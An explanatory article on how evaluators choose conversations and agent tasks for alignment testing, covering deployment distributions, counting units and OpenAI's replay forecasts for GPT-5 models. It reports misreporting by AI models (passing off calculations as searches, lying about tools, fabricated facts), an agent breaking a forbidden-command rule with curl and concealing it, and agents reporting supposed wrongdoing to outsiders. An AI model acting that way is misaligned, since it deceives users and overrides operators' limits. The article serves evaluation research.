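# Choosing which conversations and agent tasks to test for alignment: sampling, strata and claims of coverage

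## What a test context is and why evaluators must choose

Alignment testing means placing an AI system in chosen situations and checking whether it behaves as its developers and users intend. Most of these systems are large language models, programs that generate text in reply to text. Models connected to tools can also search the web, edit files or run commands on a computer. Companies test their models before release, and outside bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute also test some of them. A typical test is designed to detect a particular kind of bad behaviour, such as lying to the user about work the model did not do.

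Any test covers far fewer situations than the model will meet after release, and most of the situations it meets will differ in some respect from anything in the test. How much anyone can conclude from a good result therefore depends on which situations the evaluators chose and how they chose them.

### The parts of a test

Evaluators call the model under test the target model. Its context is everything it receives before it acts: the system prompt (standing instructions from whoever deploys the model, which users often do not see), the earlier turns of the conversation, the user and the request, the tools, the permissions, and the state of the environment, such as the files on a computer. An agent here is a model that works through a task in many steps and chooses its own tool calls. A trajectory is the full record of one conversation or agent task, including every tool call and its result.

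A prefix is the part of a trajectory up to the point where the target model's next response begins. One trajectory contains many prefixes, especially in agent work. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, note that a typical agent trajectory can involve hundreds of tool calls that depend on or change things outside the conversation. A saved prefix may therefore be missing part of the context, because it includes the text of the session but may not include the files as they stood at that moment.

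A judge, which is usually another language model but may be a person, then decides whether the target model misbehaved. In Anthropic's *Petri* (2025), an open-source testing tool, a researcher writes a seed instruction in ordinary language that describes what to investigate. A language model called the auditor makes a plan from the instruction and converses with the target model, playing the users and inventing the results of tools. The judge then reads the transcript and scores it on several dimensions, such as deception or cooperation with harmful requests.

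The failure rate is the share of trajectories or turns, within a stated set of contexts, that show a defined misbehaviour. If the set of contexts is missing, a figure of 2% could describe ordinary use or contexts designed to provoke failure. The rate also depends on the judge. Williams and colleagues treat their rates as the outputs of fixed grading procedures, which they validated but which may still make mistakes.

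### A chat and a coding task

Calculator hacking is a misbehaviour found in ordinary chat. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes the model using its browser tool as a calculator while presenting the action as a search. For example, a user might ask ChatGPT what a loan will cost over five years. The model enters the sum in the browser, reads off the answer, and replies as though it had looked something up. The number may well be right, but the model misbehaves by misrepresenting where it came from.

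The coding example comes from Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, the report published alongside the model. The system prompt barred the model from fetching web addresses with shell commands. If the approved fetching tool could not retrieve a page, the model was supposed to tell the user and suggest alternatives. When the tool failed on one page, the model argued in its reasoning that the rule did not really apply, downloaded the page with the command-line program curl, and did not tell the user that it had broken the rule.

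Both failures needed particular circumstances. A chatbot without a browser cannot pass off a calculation as a search, and the coding agent had no reason to reach for curl as long as the approved tool worked. At least eight features of such contexts can vary:

| Feature | Chat question that needs a calculation | Coding task that needs a web page |
|---|---|---|
| User | a pupil, an accountant, someone trying out the chatbot | a senior engineer, a beginner, another program |
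| Request | a loan, a dosage, a homework problem | a bug fix, a library upgrade, a data import |
| History | first message, or the fortieth | fresh session, or one with several failed attempts |
| System prompt | general, or insisting on cited sources | silent on web access, or forbidding certain commands |
| Tools | browser, calculator, both or neither | fetching tool, shell, both or neither |
| Permissions | may search freely, or must ask first | read only, or free to change live data |
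| Environment | the search works, or returns an error | the page loads, or the site blocks the tool |
| Task length | one reply, or a chain of calculations | a handful of tool calls, or several hundred |

Experiments confirm that such features can change behaviour. Using Petri, Anthropic placed models as agents inside fictional organisations, gave them routine jobs such as summarising documents, and buried evidence of wrongdoing in the files. The researchers then varied one factor at a time. The rate at which the models tried to report the wrongdoing to outsiders changed consistently with how much autonomy they had, whether the leadership was complicit, and how serious the wrongdoing was. A team that had tested only one version of this scenario could not have known how far its result depended on the set-up.

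### Counting the contexts

Evaluators cannot test every context because there are too many combinations of features. If they divide each of the eight features into just four levels, such as four types of user, four kinds of request and four lengths of history, there are 4⁸, or 65,536, combinations. A ninth feature with four levels raises the total to 262,144.

These combinations don't yet specify the wording of the user's message. If the message has ten places where either of two phrases would work, each combination has 1,024 versions, and the total for eight features exceeds 67 million. One run is also not enough to test a context, because a language model's output is usually partly random and the same context can produce good behaviour nine times and bad behaviour the tenth.

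Actual test sets are far smaller. The Petri pilot used 111 seed instructions on each of 14 models, and Anthropic itself regards that as too few to explore many possible edge cases. For the Claude Opus 5 system card Anthropic ran about 3,200 investigation sessions per model, drawn from about 1,600 scenario descriptions. If every session took a different one of the 65,536 combinations, those sessions would reach just under 5% of them. (An auditor can restart or rewind, so that one session may contain dozens of separate conversations; even so, the order of magnitude hardly changes the picture once wording enters.)

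These tests stand for enormous deployments. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) reports 2,627 million messages a day on ChatGPT's consumer plans in June 2025. Anthropic's 3,200 sessions would be one session for every 820,000 messages in a single day. This ratio only conveys the scale, because the two companies' products differ and a session is not a message.

ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users at the time of the 2025 count. Kantrowitz, in *OpenAI: ChatGPT Search Is About 20% of Google's*, reports 1.2 billion, up from 1 billion two months before. OpenAI also found, in a 2026 report on the growth of ChatGPT adoption, that people send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than when they started. At the 2025 rate of about 26 messages per user per week, 1.2 billion users would send about 31 billion messages a week, and the true figure is probably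 higher.

Evaluators do not need to test every combination. Many never occur in practice, and many others will not differ in any way that affects the model. Engineers who test ordinary software have long used this fact, for example with covering arrays, which are compact test sets that include every pair of levels without including every full combination. But to leave out a context for these reasons, an evaluator must believe either that it is rare or that the model behaves there much as it does elsewhere. Some notation helps to keep these two beliefs separate.

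### The average and the worst case

Let C be the set of all contexts the model could meet. Let P be the deployment distribution, where P(c) is the share of use that occurs in context c. Let f(c) be the probability that the model shows the defined misbehaviour in context c. P depends on the users and the product, while f depends on the model and the definition of the misbehaviour. Evaluators cannot infer f(c) from P(c), because a common context can be safe and a rare one dangerous.

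An evaluator may want to know how often the model fails in use. That is the average of f, with each context weighted by its share of use:

F = Σ P(c) · f(c), summed over all c in C.

Or the evaluator may want to know how badly the model can fail, which is the largest value of f(c) over some set S of contexts. The answer depends on S, which might contain everything an ordinary user could type or everything a determined attacker could set up.

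The average F and the worst case can differ greatly. Suppose a hypothetical coding agent is blocked by a rule in one task out of 10,000, and a forbidden command would get around the block. In this situation the agent breaks the rule with probability 0.4. In all other tasks the probability is 1 in 100,000. The average F is then 0.0001 × 0.4 + 0.9999 × 0.00001, or about 5 failures per 100,000 tasks, while the worst case is 40%. Over a million tasks, we would expect about 50 failures, 40 of them from the rare situation.

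Estimating F and finding the largest f require different samples. Evaluators who draw 3,000 tasks at random from this agent's use have a 74% chance of drawing none with the blocked path, and they would probably record no failures. Evaluators who build 100 tasks with a blocked path will see about 40 failures, but they can't derive a rate for ordinary use from that number unless they also know how often such tasks arise. To estimate F, evaluators need contexts in the proportions of P, or a record of how their sample departs from them. To find the largest f, they can ignore those proportions and look wherever failure seems likely. This search can establish only a lower bound. Finding a context with f(c) = 0.4 proves that the maximum is at least 0.4, but finding no failures doesn't rule out a worse context that nobody tried.

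Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the same probability f the elicitation probability. They estimate it by sampling many outputs from one query, and they found that a model can occasionally give harmful instructions even in response to queries it nearly always refuses. Their worst-query risk is the largest f among n queries drawn from the deployment distribution, so it tends to grow with n. They also define a behaviour frequency, the share of queries whose f is above a chosen threshold, to capture contexts where the model fails routinely.

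Their aggregate risk is the probability of at least one failure when the model answers each of n queries once:

1 − (1 − f(c₁)) · (1 − f(c₂)) · … · (1 − f(cₙ)).

If the queries are independent draws from P, each one fails with probability F before its context is known, and the expected value of the expression is 1 − (1 − F)ⁿ. With F at one in a million and a million queries, the chance of at least one failure is 63%. Given enough use, a failure somewhere can be nearly certain even when the average and maximum failure probabilities are both low. This hardly matters for a misbehaviour such as a foul joke, but the chance of at least one failure may be the most important measure when a single instance could be catastrophic.

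### What each kind of sample permits

In a random sample, every context in a stated population has a known chance of selection, so evaluators can estimate F for that population with a margin of error. Chatterji and colleagues drew about 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations uniformly, then one message from each. They excluded, among others, users who had opted out of sharing messages for training, users who gave their age as under 18, and anyone who was not logged in. Williams and colleagues uniformly sampled user turns to replay deployed conversations with a new model. They excluded business accounts and conversations with file attachments. Each study's estimates apply to the conversations left after its exclusions, and extending them to business accounts would need a further argument.

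Sample size also limits which behaviours a test can measure. In the GPT-5.4 traffic that Williams and colleagues examined after release, the judge flagged calculator hacking in 35.2 of every 100,000 responses. A random sample of 3,200 responses would contain about one case on average, and roughly a third of such samples would contain none. Even with its much larger samples, OpenAI does not expect to measure behaviours rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. On a day with 2,627 million messages, a behaviour at that frequency would occur about 13,000 times.

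A convenience sample consists of whatever contexts were easy to obtain. It describes those contexts accurately, but nobody knows the chance that any given context had of being included, so evaluators can't calculate a margin of error for the wider population. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a study of conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan that shares its main title with the OpenAI paper, correctly presents its estimates as descriptions of the participants rather than as national figures. Generalizing from a convenience sample can produce large errors. Chatterji and colleagues mention an analysis that gathered examples from Reddit, Quora and online articles and ranked therapy and companionship as the most common use of generative AI. In their own random sample, relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9% of messages.

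Convenience samples can still be useful when someone has checked them against actual deployment. WildChat is a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, whose users agreed to publication in return for free access to a chatbot. Williams and colleagues drew 100,000 of these conversations at random, but they are still a convenience sample of present-day use. Failure rates estimated from them differed from the rates in deployment by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for estimates from recent OpenAI traffic. That loss of accuracy is tolerable for an outside auditor with no access to company logs, but the check covered only chat, so the result can't be assumed to hold for agents.

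A curated set contains contexts that someone picked or wrote for a purpose, usually because failure seemed likely there. Its failure rate therefore depends on the selection as much as on the model. Anthropic acknowledges that absolute scores on its 3,200 sessions depend on the mix of scenarios, and that the scores are mainly useful for comparing models on the same mix. Even those comparisons may not hold in deployment. OpenAI's curated set, Challenging Prompts, consists of real user prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. Williams and colleagues looked at kinds of disallowed content whose frequency in deployment changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The curated set predicted the direction of the change correctly in 54% of cases, compared with 92% for a uniform sample of real traffic.

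A curated set does establish that a failure can happen. In some of the whistleblowing scenarios, the supposed wrongdoing was explicitly harmless, such as putting sugar in candy, and models sometimes tried to report it anyway. Even one such transcript gives developers something specific to investigate, whatever the overall score, but it doesn't show how often a real company's agent would do the same.

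## Which population of contexts a claim is about

In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) trace calculator hacking to one model version, GPT-5.1 Thinking. Tests of earlier versions could not have measured how often it would happen. A failure rate therefore means little unless the evaluator specifies its population: the product, the users, the period, the model version and the safeguards around the model.

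A description of the contexts a claim covers should include safeguards, because they change behaviour without changing the model. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) describes two hypothetical clinical systems that use the same model. One passes each question straight to the model, so a user who asks about a drug interaction gets an answer at once. The other requires the model to ask about the patient's history, medicines and allergies before it recommends anything, and testing the model alone cannot reveal this difference.

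Evaluators also cannot assume that a safeguard works equally well on every model. In 180 transcripts from three frontier models, Vishwarupe and colleagues found that a prompt asking for answers that users could check raised one model's score for giving such answers to the maximum but had no measurable effect on another's. Sheahan and Carroll avoided this problem by comparing simulations and live traffic that both ran with OpenAI's full set of safeguards.

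### The operational profile

Software testers can draw tests from an operational profile, which Musa (1993), in *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering*, defines as a quantitative characterization of how a system will be used. StickyMinds' *More reliable software faster and cheaper* describes it more concretely as a complete set of operations with their probabilities, where an operation is a major task that returns control to the system when it is complete.

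The running example is Fone Follower, a telephone system that processes voice and fax calls. In slides by Musa (1999), a voice call with no pager involved has probability 0.18 if someone answers and 0.17 if no one does. A fax call has probability 0.15, and other operations make up the remaining 0.50.

Testers then draw their cases in these proportions, so that about 150 of 1,000 tests would process a fax. The most common operations get the most tests, so if a deadline cuts testing short, the untested operations are mostly rare ones. If the profile is right, the share of tests that fail estimates the share of operations that will fail in use. That share is the average F from the previous section, with a P short enough to write down.

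Such a profile is much harder to write for a language model than for a telephone system. A telephone system has a limited list of things to do, and a fax call has a beginning and an end. There is no such list for a chatbot, where the same request may take one reply or a day of tool calls, and the chance of failure may depend on everything that came before. Evaluators can still write a profile over broad groups of tasks, but they first have to decide what counts as one use.

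### What to count

Suppose a product has 100 conversations, of which 95 have 2 turns and 5 have 100 turns, where a turn is one user message and the model's reply. If evaluators draw conversations at random, about 5% of their sample will be long conversations. If they draw turns at random, about 72% of their sample will come from long conversations, which contain 500 of the 690 turns. Both samples are random, but the first represents the product's conversations and the second represents its turns.

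Suppose also that each reply fails independently, with probability 0.1% in a short conversation and 1% in a long one. A developer could then truthfully publish any of three failure rates. If evaluators pick one turn from each conversation, they should expect a rate of about 0.15%. The rate over all turns is 0.75%. The share of conversations with at least one failure is 3.4%, more than twenty times the first figure.

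The failure rate is different again when counted per user. If one person had all five long conversations and 95 other people had one short conversation each, about 1.2% of users would encounter a failure. That rate counts the heavy user once, although that person should expect about five failures.

OpenAI's publications use different units. *How People Use ChatGPT* took one message from each sampled conversation. Signals, OpenAI's public series of usage statistics, uses a uniform sample over messages, and some reported shares differ as a result, according to OpenAI's *Download data and methodology*. In its report on the growth of ChatGPT adoption, OpenAI calculated shares over the users active in the week before each month began.

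| Unit | Question that the failure rate answers | What the rate can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation or agent task | How likely is a session to go wrong? | Some sessions are far longer than others |
| Turn | How often does a single reply go wrong? | Failures may cluster in a few sessions |
| User | What share of people meet a failure? | Heavy users may meet many |
| Hour of agent work | How many failures build up while agents run? | Models work at different speeds |
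| Consequential action | When the model takes a step that matters, how often is the step wrong? | The model may also mislead users without taking such a step |

Counting by hours is most useful to someone who leaves agents running unattended. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) studied Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other office work. On 11 June 2026 the median OpenAI employee had Codex working for 2.5 hours. Employees at the 99th percentile averaged about 71 hours a day by running several agents at once, so one of them counts as much as about 28 median colleagues. A drawback of counting by hours is that a model that runs twice as fast, but behaves identically at every step, will fail twice as often per hour.

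Consequential actions, such as deleting data or sending a payment, can be rare in ordinary agent use. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers millions of interactions in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and its public API, through which other software calls its models. According to a summary by the newsletter Latent Space, a human appeared to be involved in about 73% of tool calls, and only 0.8% of calls appeared irreversible. At that rate, a random sample of 3,000 tool calls would contain about 24 irreversible ones. Evaluators who care about those actions should sample them separately and report what share lacked authorisation.

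This is different from giving severe cases extra weight in an average over everything. *Beyond Benchmark Islands* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes weights proportional to deployment, which estimate average behaviour in deployment, from extra weight on high-consequence scenarios, which produces an assessment of risk. A regulator may want such an assessment, but nobody can later check it against a plain count of failures in traffic.

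For agents, the task is usually a better default unit than the turn. An agent may take hundreds of harmless steps before one act of misconduct, so if evaluators measure misconduct per step, longer tasks will look safer than they are.

### What usage studies show

*How People Use ChatGPT* classifies nearly 80% of consumer use as practical guidance, seeking information or writing. About 49% of messages ask for information or advice, 40% ask the model to produce something, and 11% only express a view or feeling.

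The OpenAI paper found that only 4.2% of the messages it studied concerned computer programming, whereas Handa and colleagues at Anthropic found that programming made up 33% of work-related conversations with Claude. The OpenAI paper attributes the gap partly to different users and notes that the Claude figure covers only requests that might belong to a job. An evaluator who used either percentage as coding's share of "AI use" would be making a claim about a population that neither company measured.

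Agents take up a small or an overwhelming part of use, depending on the unit. Johnston and colleagues compared Codex with ChatGPT over the 28 days to 11 June 2026. They counted people and also output tokens, the word fragments that models write:

| Population | Active users who used Codex | Codex share of output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Individual accounts | under 1% | 16.5% |
| Organisational accounts | 17.3% | 63.3% |
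| OpenAI workers | almost all | 99.8% |

The same gap appears within single professions. Among engineers in outside organisations, Codex produced an average of 26.8% of each engineer's output tokens, but 88.3% of their combined output tokens. The average is lower because many engineers didn't use Codex, while those who did generated most of the tokens. Among legal staff, the two figures were 1.9% and 17.6%.

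Token counts are a poor measure of opportunities to misbehave, since an agent may write thousands of tokens on one harmless file. But they do show that a test set that includes agent tasks in proportion to their number of users would barely cover most of what the models write for organisations.

Product names don't cleanly separate chat from agent work, either. Johnston and colleagues found that 21.9% of ChatGPT turns and 60.3% of Codex turns called at least one external tool. A test population of "ChatGPT conversations" with no tools would misrepresent more than a fifth of ChatGPT turns.

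The content of the work differs too. OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* reports that business customers use ChatGPT most often for writing, while nearly 75% of their messages to agents are about coding and running systems or other agents. According to Latent Space's summary, about half of all tool calls on Anthropic's public API are for software engineering. Neither company's figures describe the whole market, and they can't be added together directly because OpenAI counts messages and Anthropic counts tool calls.

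All these shares are evidence about only some features of a context. The OpenAI studies sort requests into categories such as "code implementation" or "data analysis". Those categories do not show how often an agent finds that its approved tool is broken and a forbidden one is available, which is what mattered in the Claude Opus 5 example.

### What the data leave out

OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) runs to September 2026 and excludes business accounts and Codex. OpenAI warns that it probably underrepresents business and technical use. The samples also omit opted-out users, deleted conversations, and accounts that OpenAI had deactivated or banned. Some of these gaps may matter more for alignment than for economics, because people may delete the conversations that went badly, and banned accounts presumably contain more attempts at misuse than the rest.

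The agent studies also leave out some contexts. Anthropic examined about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026, so its findings don't cover runs that another program starts and nobody watches. Johnston and colleagues likewise excluded scripted runs from their measure of working time. They estimated task difficulty from a 0.1% sample of individual accounts whose owners allowed training on their data, so those estimates don't describe use by companies.

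Old public data can miss a whole kind of use. In the WildChat sample that Sheahan and Carroll replayed, about 67% of conversations had two user turns or fewer. Their prediction errors were about 37 times larger for the six misbehaviours they considered most relevant to agents, such as misreporting finished work, than for the other categories. They measured those errors against ChatGPT traffic, which itself has far fewer agentic conversations than Codex traffic.

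### How the population moves

Even a complete profile describes only the period in which someone collected it. *How People Use ChatGPT* reports that messages unrelated to work rose from 53% of consumer use in June 2024 to 73% a year later. Most of this change came from existing users changing how they used the product, so an evaluator who tracked only who the users were would have missed most of it.

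Agent use has changed faster. Johnston and colleagues found that OpenAI's legal and recruiting staff generated almost none of their output with Codex in January 2026. The share reached about 20% by early April and about 75% within another month. When use changes this quickly, a population defined for an evaluation can be out of date before evaluators finish testing.

### Abilities, habits and laboratories

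A new model may be able to do things that no user has yet asked of any model. Such requests don't appear in past traffic, so past traffic is a bad forecast of how often users will make them. In December 2025, 2.1% of individual Codex users sent at least one request that would have taken an experienced person eight hours or more. Johnston and colleagues estimate that 25.6% did by May 2026. Evaluators who sampled tasks from December's traffic would have had few examples of the long tasks that many more users were requesting by May.

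People can also give models less autonomy than the models can handle. The longest-running Claude Code sessions grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in three months. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)* notes that the increase was smooth across model releases, which suggests that existing models could already work with more autonomy than users gave them. For contexts missing from usage data, evaluators have to write the tasks themselves and assume a frequency, which they should label as an assumption.

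The problem is harder when users change their behaviour in response to a new model, because P then depends on the model. Consider a hypothetical agent that users leave unattended in 1% of tasks, and that breaks a rule in 2% of those, producing 20 violations per 100,000 tasks. Its successor breaks the rule half as often, but users trust it enough to leave it unattended in 4% of tasks, so it produces 40 violations per 100,000. Although the successor behaves better when unattended, it is worse for the world by this count because users leave it unattended more often. This mechanism is plausible, since according to the same summary of Anthropic's findings, experienced users approve the agent's actions automatically more often than new users do.

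Within a single conversation, the context also depends on the model. By the fortieth turn, it includes 39 of the model's replies and the user's reactions to them. If evaluators replay a saved conversation with a new model, they test it in a context shaped by the previous model's replies. Williams and colleagues measured the error this causes in chat.

Laboratories also use models internally before they release them, and a test that samples only customer traffic does not cover that period. OpenAI's own staff have no limits on how much they use the models, and much of their work is close to the systems the company is building. In the week before 11 June, nearly 28.6% of the staff who used Codex ran five or more agents at once at some point, according to Johnston and colleagues. About two thirds of outside users never ran two at once. Internal use needs its own profile and failure rate, and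 the laboratory can sample it directly because it already exists before release.

### Whether a deployment distribution exists before deployment

Before release, there is no outside use to sample. Future use depends on the price, the usage limits, what competitors offer and how well the model works. It may also depend on the test itself, since a developer who finds that the model misuses its browser may remove the browser. A sceptic can fairly say that P is undetermined before release, not merely unknown, because the decisions that will settle it have not been made.

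The sceptic is right about this, but evaluators can still make a useful forecast if they state the mix of chats and agent tasks it assumes. Suppose a model fails in 10 of every 100,000 chats and in 800 of every 100,000 agent tasks. If 5% of sessions are agent tasks, the forecast is about 50 failures per 100,000 sessions. If 20% are, the forecast is 168. Neither forecast requires a true mix to exist in advance. A hospital or a bank can also calculate a forecast from its own proportions if the developer publishes the rate for each group rather than only the total.

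If such a forecast is wrong, evaluators can also learn why. If agent tasks are 20% of sessions and the observed rate is 168, the evaluators measured the model's failure rates correctly but misjudged how people would use it. If the rate is 300 at that mix, the model fails more often in at least one group than the test found. Developers should commit to a mix before they see the results, because otherwise they can choose whichever one makes the model look safest.

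Stating the mix of contexts does not make up for groups that are too broad. The work called "agent tasks" changed between December 2025 and May 2026, and a forecast based on one unchanging group would have missed the change. If the tests included no day-long tasks, the evaluators have no failure rate for them and cannot estimate how much they add to overall failures, whatever frequency they assume.

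## Sampling in proportion to use

A developer that has released a model has a record of how people use its product. Before the next release, it can take conversations from that record, have the new model answer in place of the old one, and count the failures. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI call this deployment simulation. The method weights each context by its share of recent use, so evaluators don't have to guess the mix. In December 2025, three of the researchers published a post on evaluations built from production traffic, and the 2026 paper uses slightly refined versions of that post's misalignment categories.

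### How replay works

Suppose that GPT-5.2 is in use and OpenAI wants to forecast how GPT-5.4 will behave.

1. The researchers draw user turns uniformly at random from recent conversations with GPT-5.2. If a draw lands on the third message of a ten-message conversation, where the user asks what a loan will cost over five years, they keep everything up to and including that message and delete the rest.
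2. GPT-5.4 writes the next response to this prefix, in an environment that imitates the live product.
3. An automated audit searches the new responses for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. The researchers add any important discoveries to their list of categories and freeze a grader for each one. A grader is the set of instructions that a judge model follows when it decides whether a response counts as a failure. The share of responses that it flags is the forecast.
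5. After release, the researchers run the same graders on real GPT-5.4 traffic. They check whether they had missed an important kind of misbehaviour, whether the known kinds rose or fell as predicted, and how close the forecast rates were.

Freezing the graders ensures that a gap between forecast and outcome can't come from a change in the measurement. But a grader that misses half of all cases will do so both before and after release, so the forecast and the outcome can agree closely while both are half the true rate. Close agreement is therefore evidence that the replay was realistic, but the graders need separate validation.

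The method replaces the unknown deployment distribution with a known one from the recent past. Let D(h) be the share of user turns with prefix h, and let f(h) be the probability that the new model fails when it responds to h. Replay estimates

Σ D_old(h) · f(h), summed over all prefixes h,

while the rate after release is

Σ D_new(h) · f(h).

The researchers don't need to specify D_old, because a uniform sample includes each kind of prefix roughly in proportion to how often it occurred. The forecast can still be wrong if D changes between the two deployments, or if the replay environment makes the model behave differently than it does in the product. All the resulting rates are per turn, since each grader labels only the final response.

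### The GPT-5 forecasts

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four deployments between August 2025 and March 2026. Roughly 200,000 came from each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and 700,000 from GPT-5.4. The study covers only the "Thinking" versions of these models, which write out private reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer.

The graders tracked 20 categories. Eleven concern content that OpenAI disallows, such as harassment or help with violent crime. The other nine include inventing tool results, claiming to work in the background, and asking for needless confirmation instead of doing the task. The researchers made their forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 when the outcomes were already available, but they finalized their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the outcomes.

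They compared replay with two simpler forecasts. One keeps each rate the same as under the previous model. The other uses OpenAI's curated set, Challenging Prompts. Scores on that set are not deployment rates, so for each category the researchers fitted a straight line between the logarithm of the score and the logarithm of the deployment rate. Each line has two parameters and uses data from only three models, which is very little. There is almost no data for extremism, because the three earlier models produced no unsafe responses on that part of the set. Challenging Prompts covers only nine of the 20 categories.

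### Predicting rises and falls

A developer about to release a model may first want to know which misbehaviours will become more common. The accuracies mentioned earlier come from just 13 large changes across the three releases. Replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%) and Challenging Prompts in 7 (54%). With smaller changes included, replay was right in 20 of 27 cases and Challenging Prompts in 16.

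Extremism accounts for part of this gap. Challenging Prompts showed no change in that category at any of the three releases, and the researchers counted each tie as an error. Without extremism the score is 9 of 10 for replay and 7 of 10 for Challenging Prompts. Counting the ties is still reasonable, since a test set that no model fails can't predict a rise. But the evidence that replay is better in general is weaker than the headline percentages suggest. Only four of the 13 cases come from the GPT-5.4 forecasts, and replay was right in all four and Challenging Prompts in two.

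Replay mispredicted only one large change, a rise in disallowed sexual content with GPT-5.2. The rate in deployment rose from 53.0 to 88.7 per 100,000 responses, while the simulated rate fell from 56.2 to 37.8.

### Predicting the rates

Williams and colleagues measure error by dividing the larger of the forecast and true rates by the smaller. If the true rate is 10 in 100,000, forecasts of 20 and 5 in 100,000 are both wrong by a factor of 2. OpenAI reports a median error of 1.5 on this measure.

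Across 60 pairs of category and release, the forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. A forecaster who knew only that invented facts are common and extremism is rare would also achieve a high correlation, because some categories are far more common than others in every release. Comparing replay with the previous model's rate is a harder test, because that rate already reflects these differences.

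Replay did not pass that test for GPT-5.4. It had the better score in 11 of 20 categories, and its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). A few categories show how mixed the results were:

| Failures per 100,000 responses | GPT-5.2 in use | Replay forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
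| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Replay correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple. Using the previous rate as the forecast could not have predicted this, because it assumes no change. But replay's forecast for calculator hacking was too low by a factor of 21. It predicted a steep fall from GPT-5.2's rate, and the rate more than tripled. For disallowed content, the forecasts were too low in eight of the 11 categories. When a developer is deciding whether to release a model, underestimating how often it will misbehave is usually worse than overestimating it.

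The averages also depend on how the researchers scored the forecasts. If K of N responses in deployment are failures and the forecast rate is p, the loss is

−[K · log p + (N − K) · log(1 − p)].

The loss is large when the forecast made the observed count improbable, and it gives common misbehaviours much more weight than rare ones. Replay does better on lying about tools and worse on fabricated facts by nearly the same amount, and calculator hacking accounts for most of the remaining difference. Without that category, replay would have scored about the same as the previous rate. The researchers chose this score in advance because it suits a statistical test, although they consider the simple ratio of the two rates closer to what matters in practice.

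Replay outperformed the previous rate more often in categories that changed more. Measured by the ratio, its error was smaller in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. We would expect this, since assuming no change is nearly right when little changes. This pattern doesn't help a developer choose between the two forecasts before release, because nobody yet knows which categories will change.

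### Corrections after the outcomes were known

OpenAI describes the GPT-5.4 forecasts as pre-registered, meaning that the researchers filed them publicly in advance. According to the paper's appendix, the researchers first filed forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. They then made the simulation more realistic and filed new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but one day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. During the analysis they found and corrected two mistakes.

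| Version of the forecasts | Against GPT-5.2's rate | Against Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | better in 11 of 20, p = 0.64 | better in 7 of 9, p = 0.13 |
| 20 April, outcomes still unseen | better in 12 of 20, p = 0.20 | better in 8 of 9, p = 0.006 |
| Final, corrected with outcomes known | better in 11 of 20, p = 0.66 | better in 6 of 9, p = 0.047 |

The researchers calculated these p-values by reversing the signs of the categories' differences in loss in every possible combination. With nine categories, there are 512 combinations. In the final version, 24 of them favoured replay at least as strongly as the real data did, which gives a p-value of 24/512, or 0.047.

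Two mistakes had favoured replay, so correcting them weakened the researchers' result. One had made the Challenging Prompts forecasts worse. The other was a copying error that put GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts at 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the previous rate a worse forecast. The researchers state that replay's final advantage over Challenging Prompts should not count as confirmatory. The April forecasts were fair in that nobody had seen the outcomes, but only the March forecasts could have informed the decision to release GPT-5.4, and those did not clearly beat either simpler method.

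### Where the errors came from

To find out why forecasts missed, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4 on prefixes from its own deployment. This could only be done after release, and it gave them three rates to compare for each category:

- GPT-5.4 in real use
- GPT-5.4 replayed on GPT-5.4's prefixes
- GPT-5.4 replayed on GPT-5.2's prefixes, which is the original forecast

Real use and the replay on GPT-5.4's own prefixes have the same model and mix of prefixes, so any difference between their rates beyond chance must come from the environment, such as a browser tool that returns something different in the simulation. The researchers call this environment fidelity error. The two replays share a model and an environment but use prefixes from different deployments, so the difference between their rates measures prefix error.

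The two errors can offset each other. Suppose a misbehaviour occurs 20 times per 100,000 responses in real use, 10 times when GPT-5.4 replays its own prefixes, and 15 times when it replays GPT-5.2's. The environment halves the rate and the older prefixes raise it by half, so the forecast is too low by a factor of only 1.33. Both errors can therefore be substantial even when the forecast is good, and fixing only one can make the forecast worse.

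For GPT-5.4, the environment caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect that the main cause was a sampling pipeline that differed from ChatGPT's, and they have since changed it. Tools are a more lasting problem because their results depend on web pages, files and services that change after the original conversation. This can affect calculator hacking, which requires a browser that the model can misuse. The request that triggers it may be an ordinary sum, which users were presumably also sending to GPT-5.2.

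OpenAI regards this as good news, because improving a simulation is easier than predicting how people will change their behaviour. That conclusion is sound for successive models in one series, released a few months apart to largely the same users. The 2.5 figure does not indicate how much prefixes would matter after a major change in the product.

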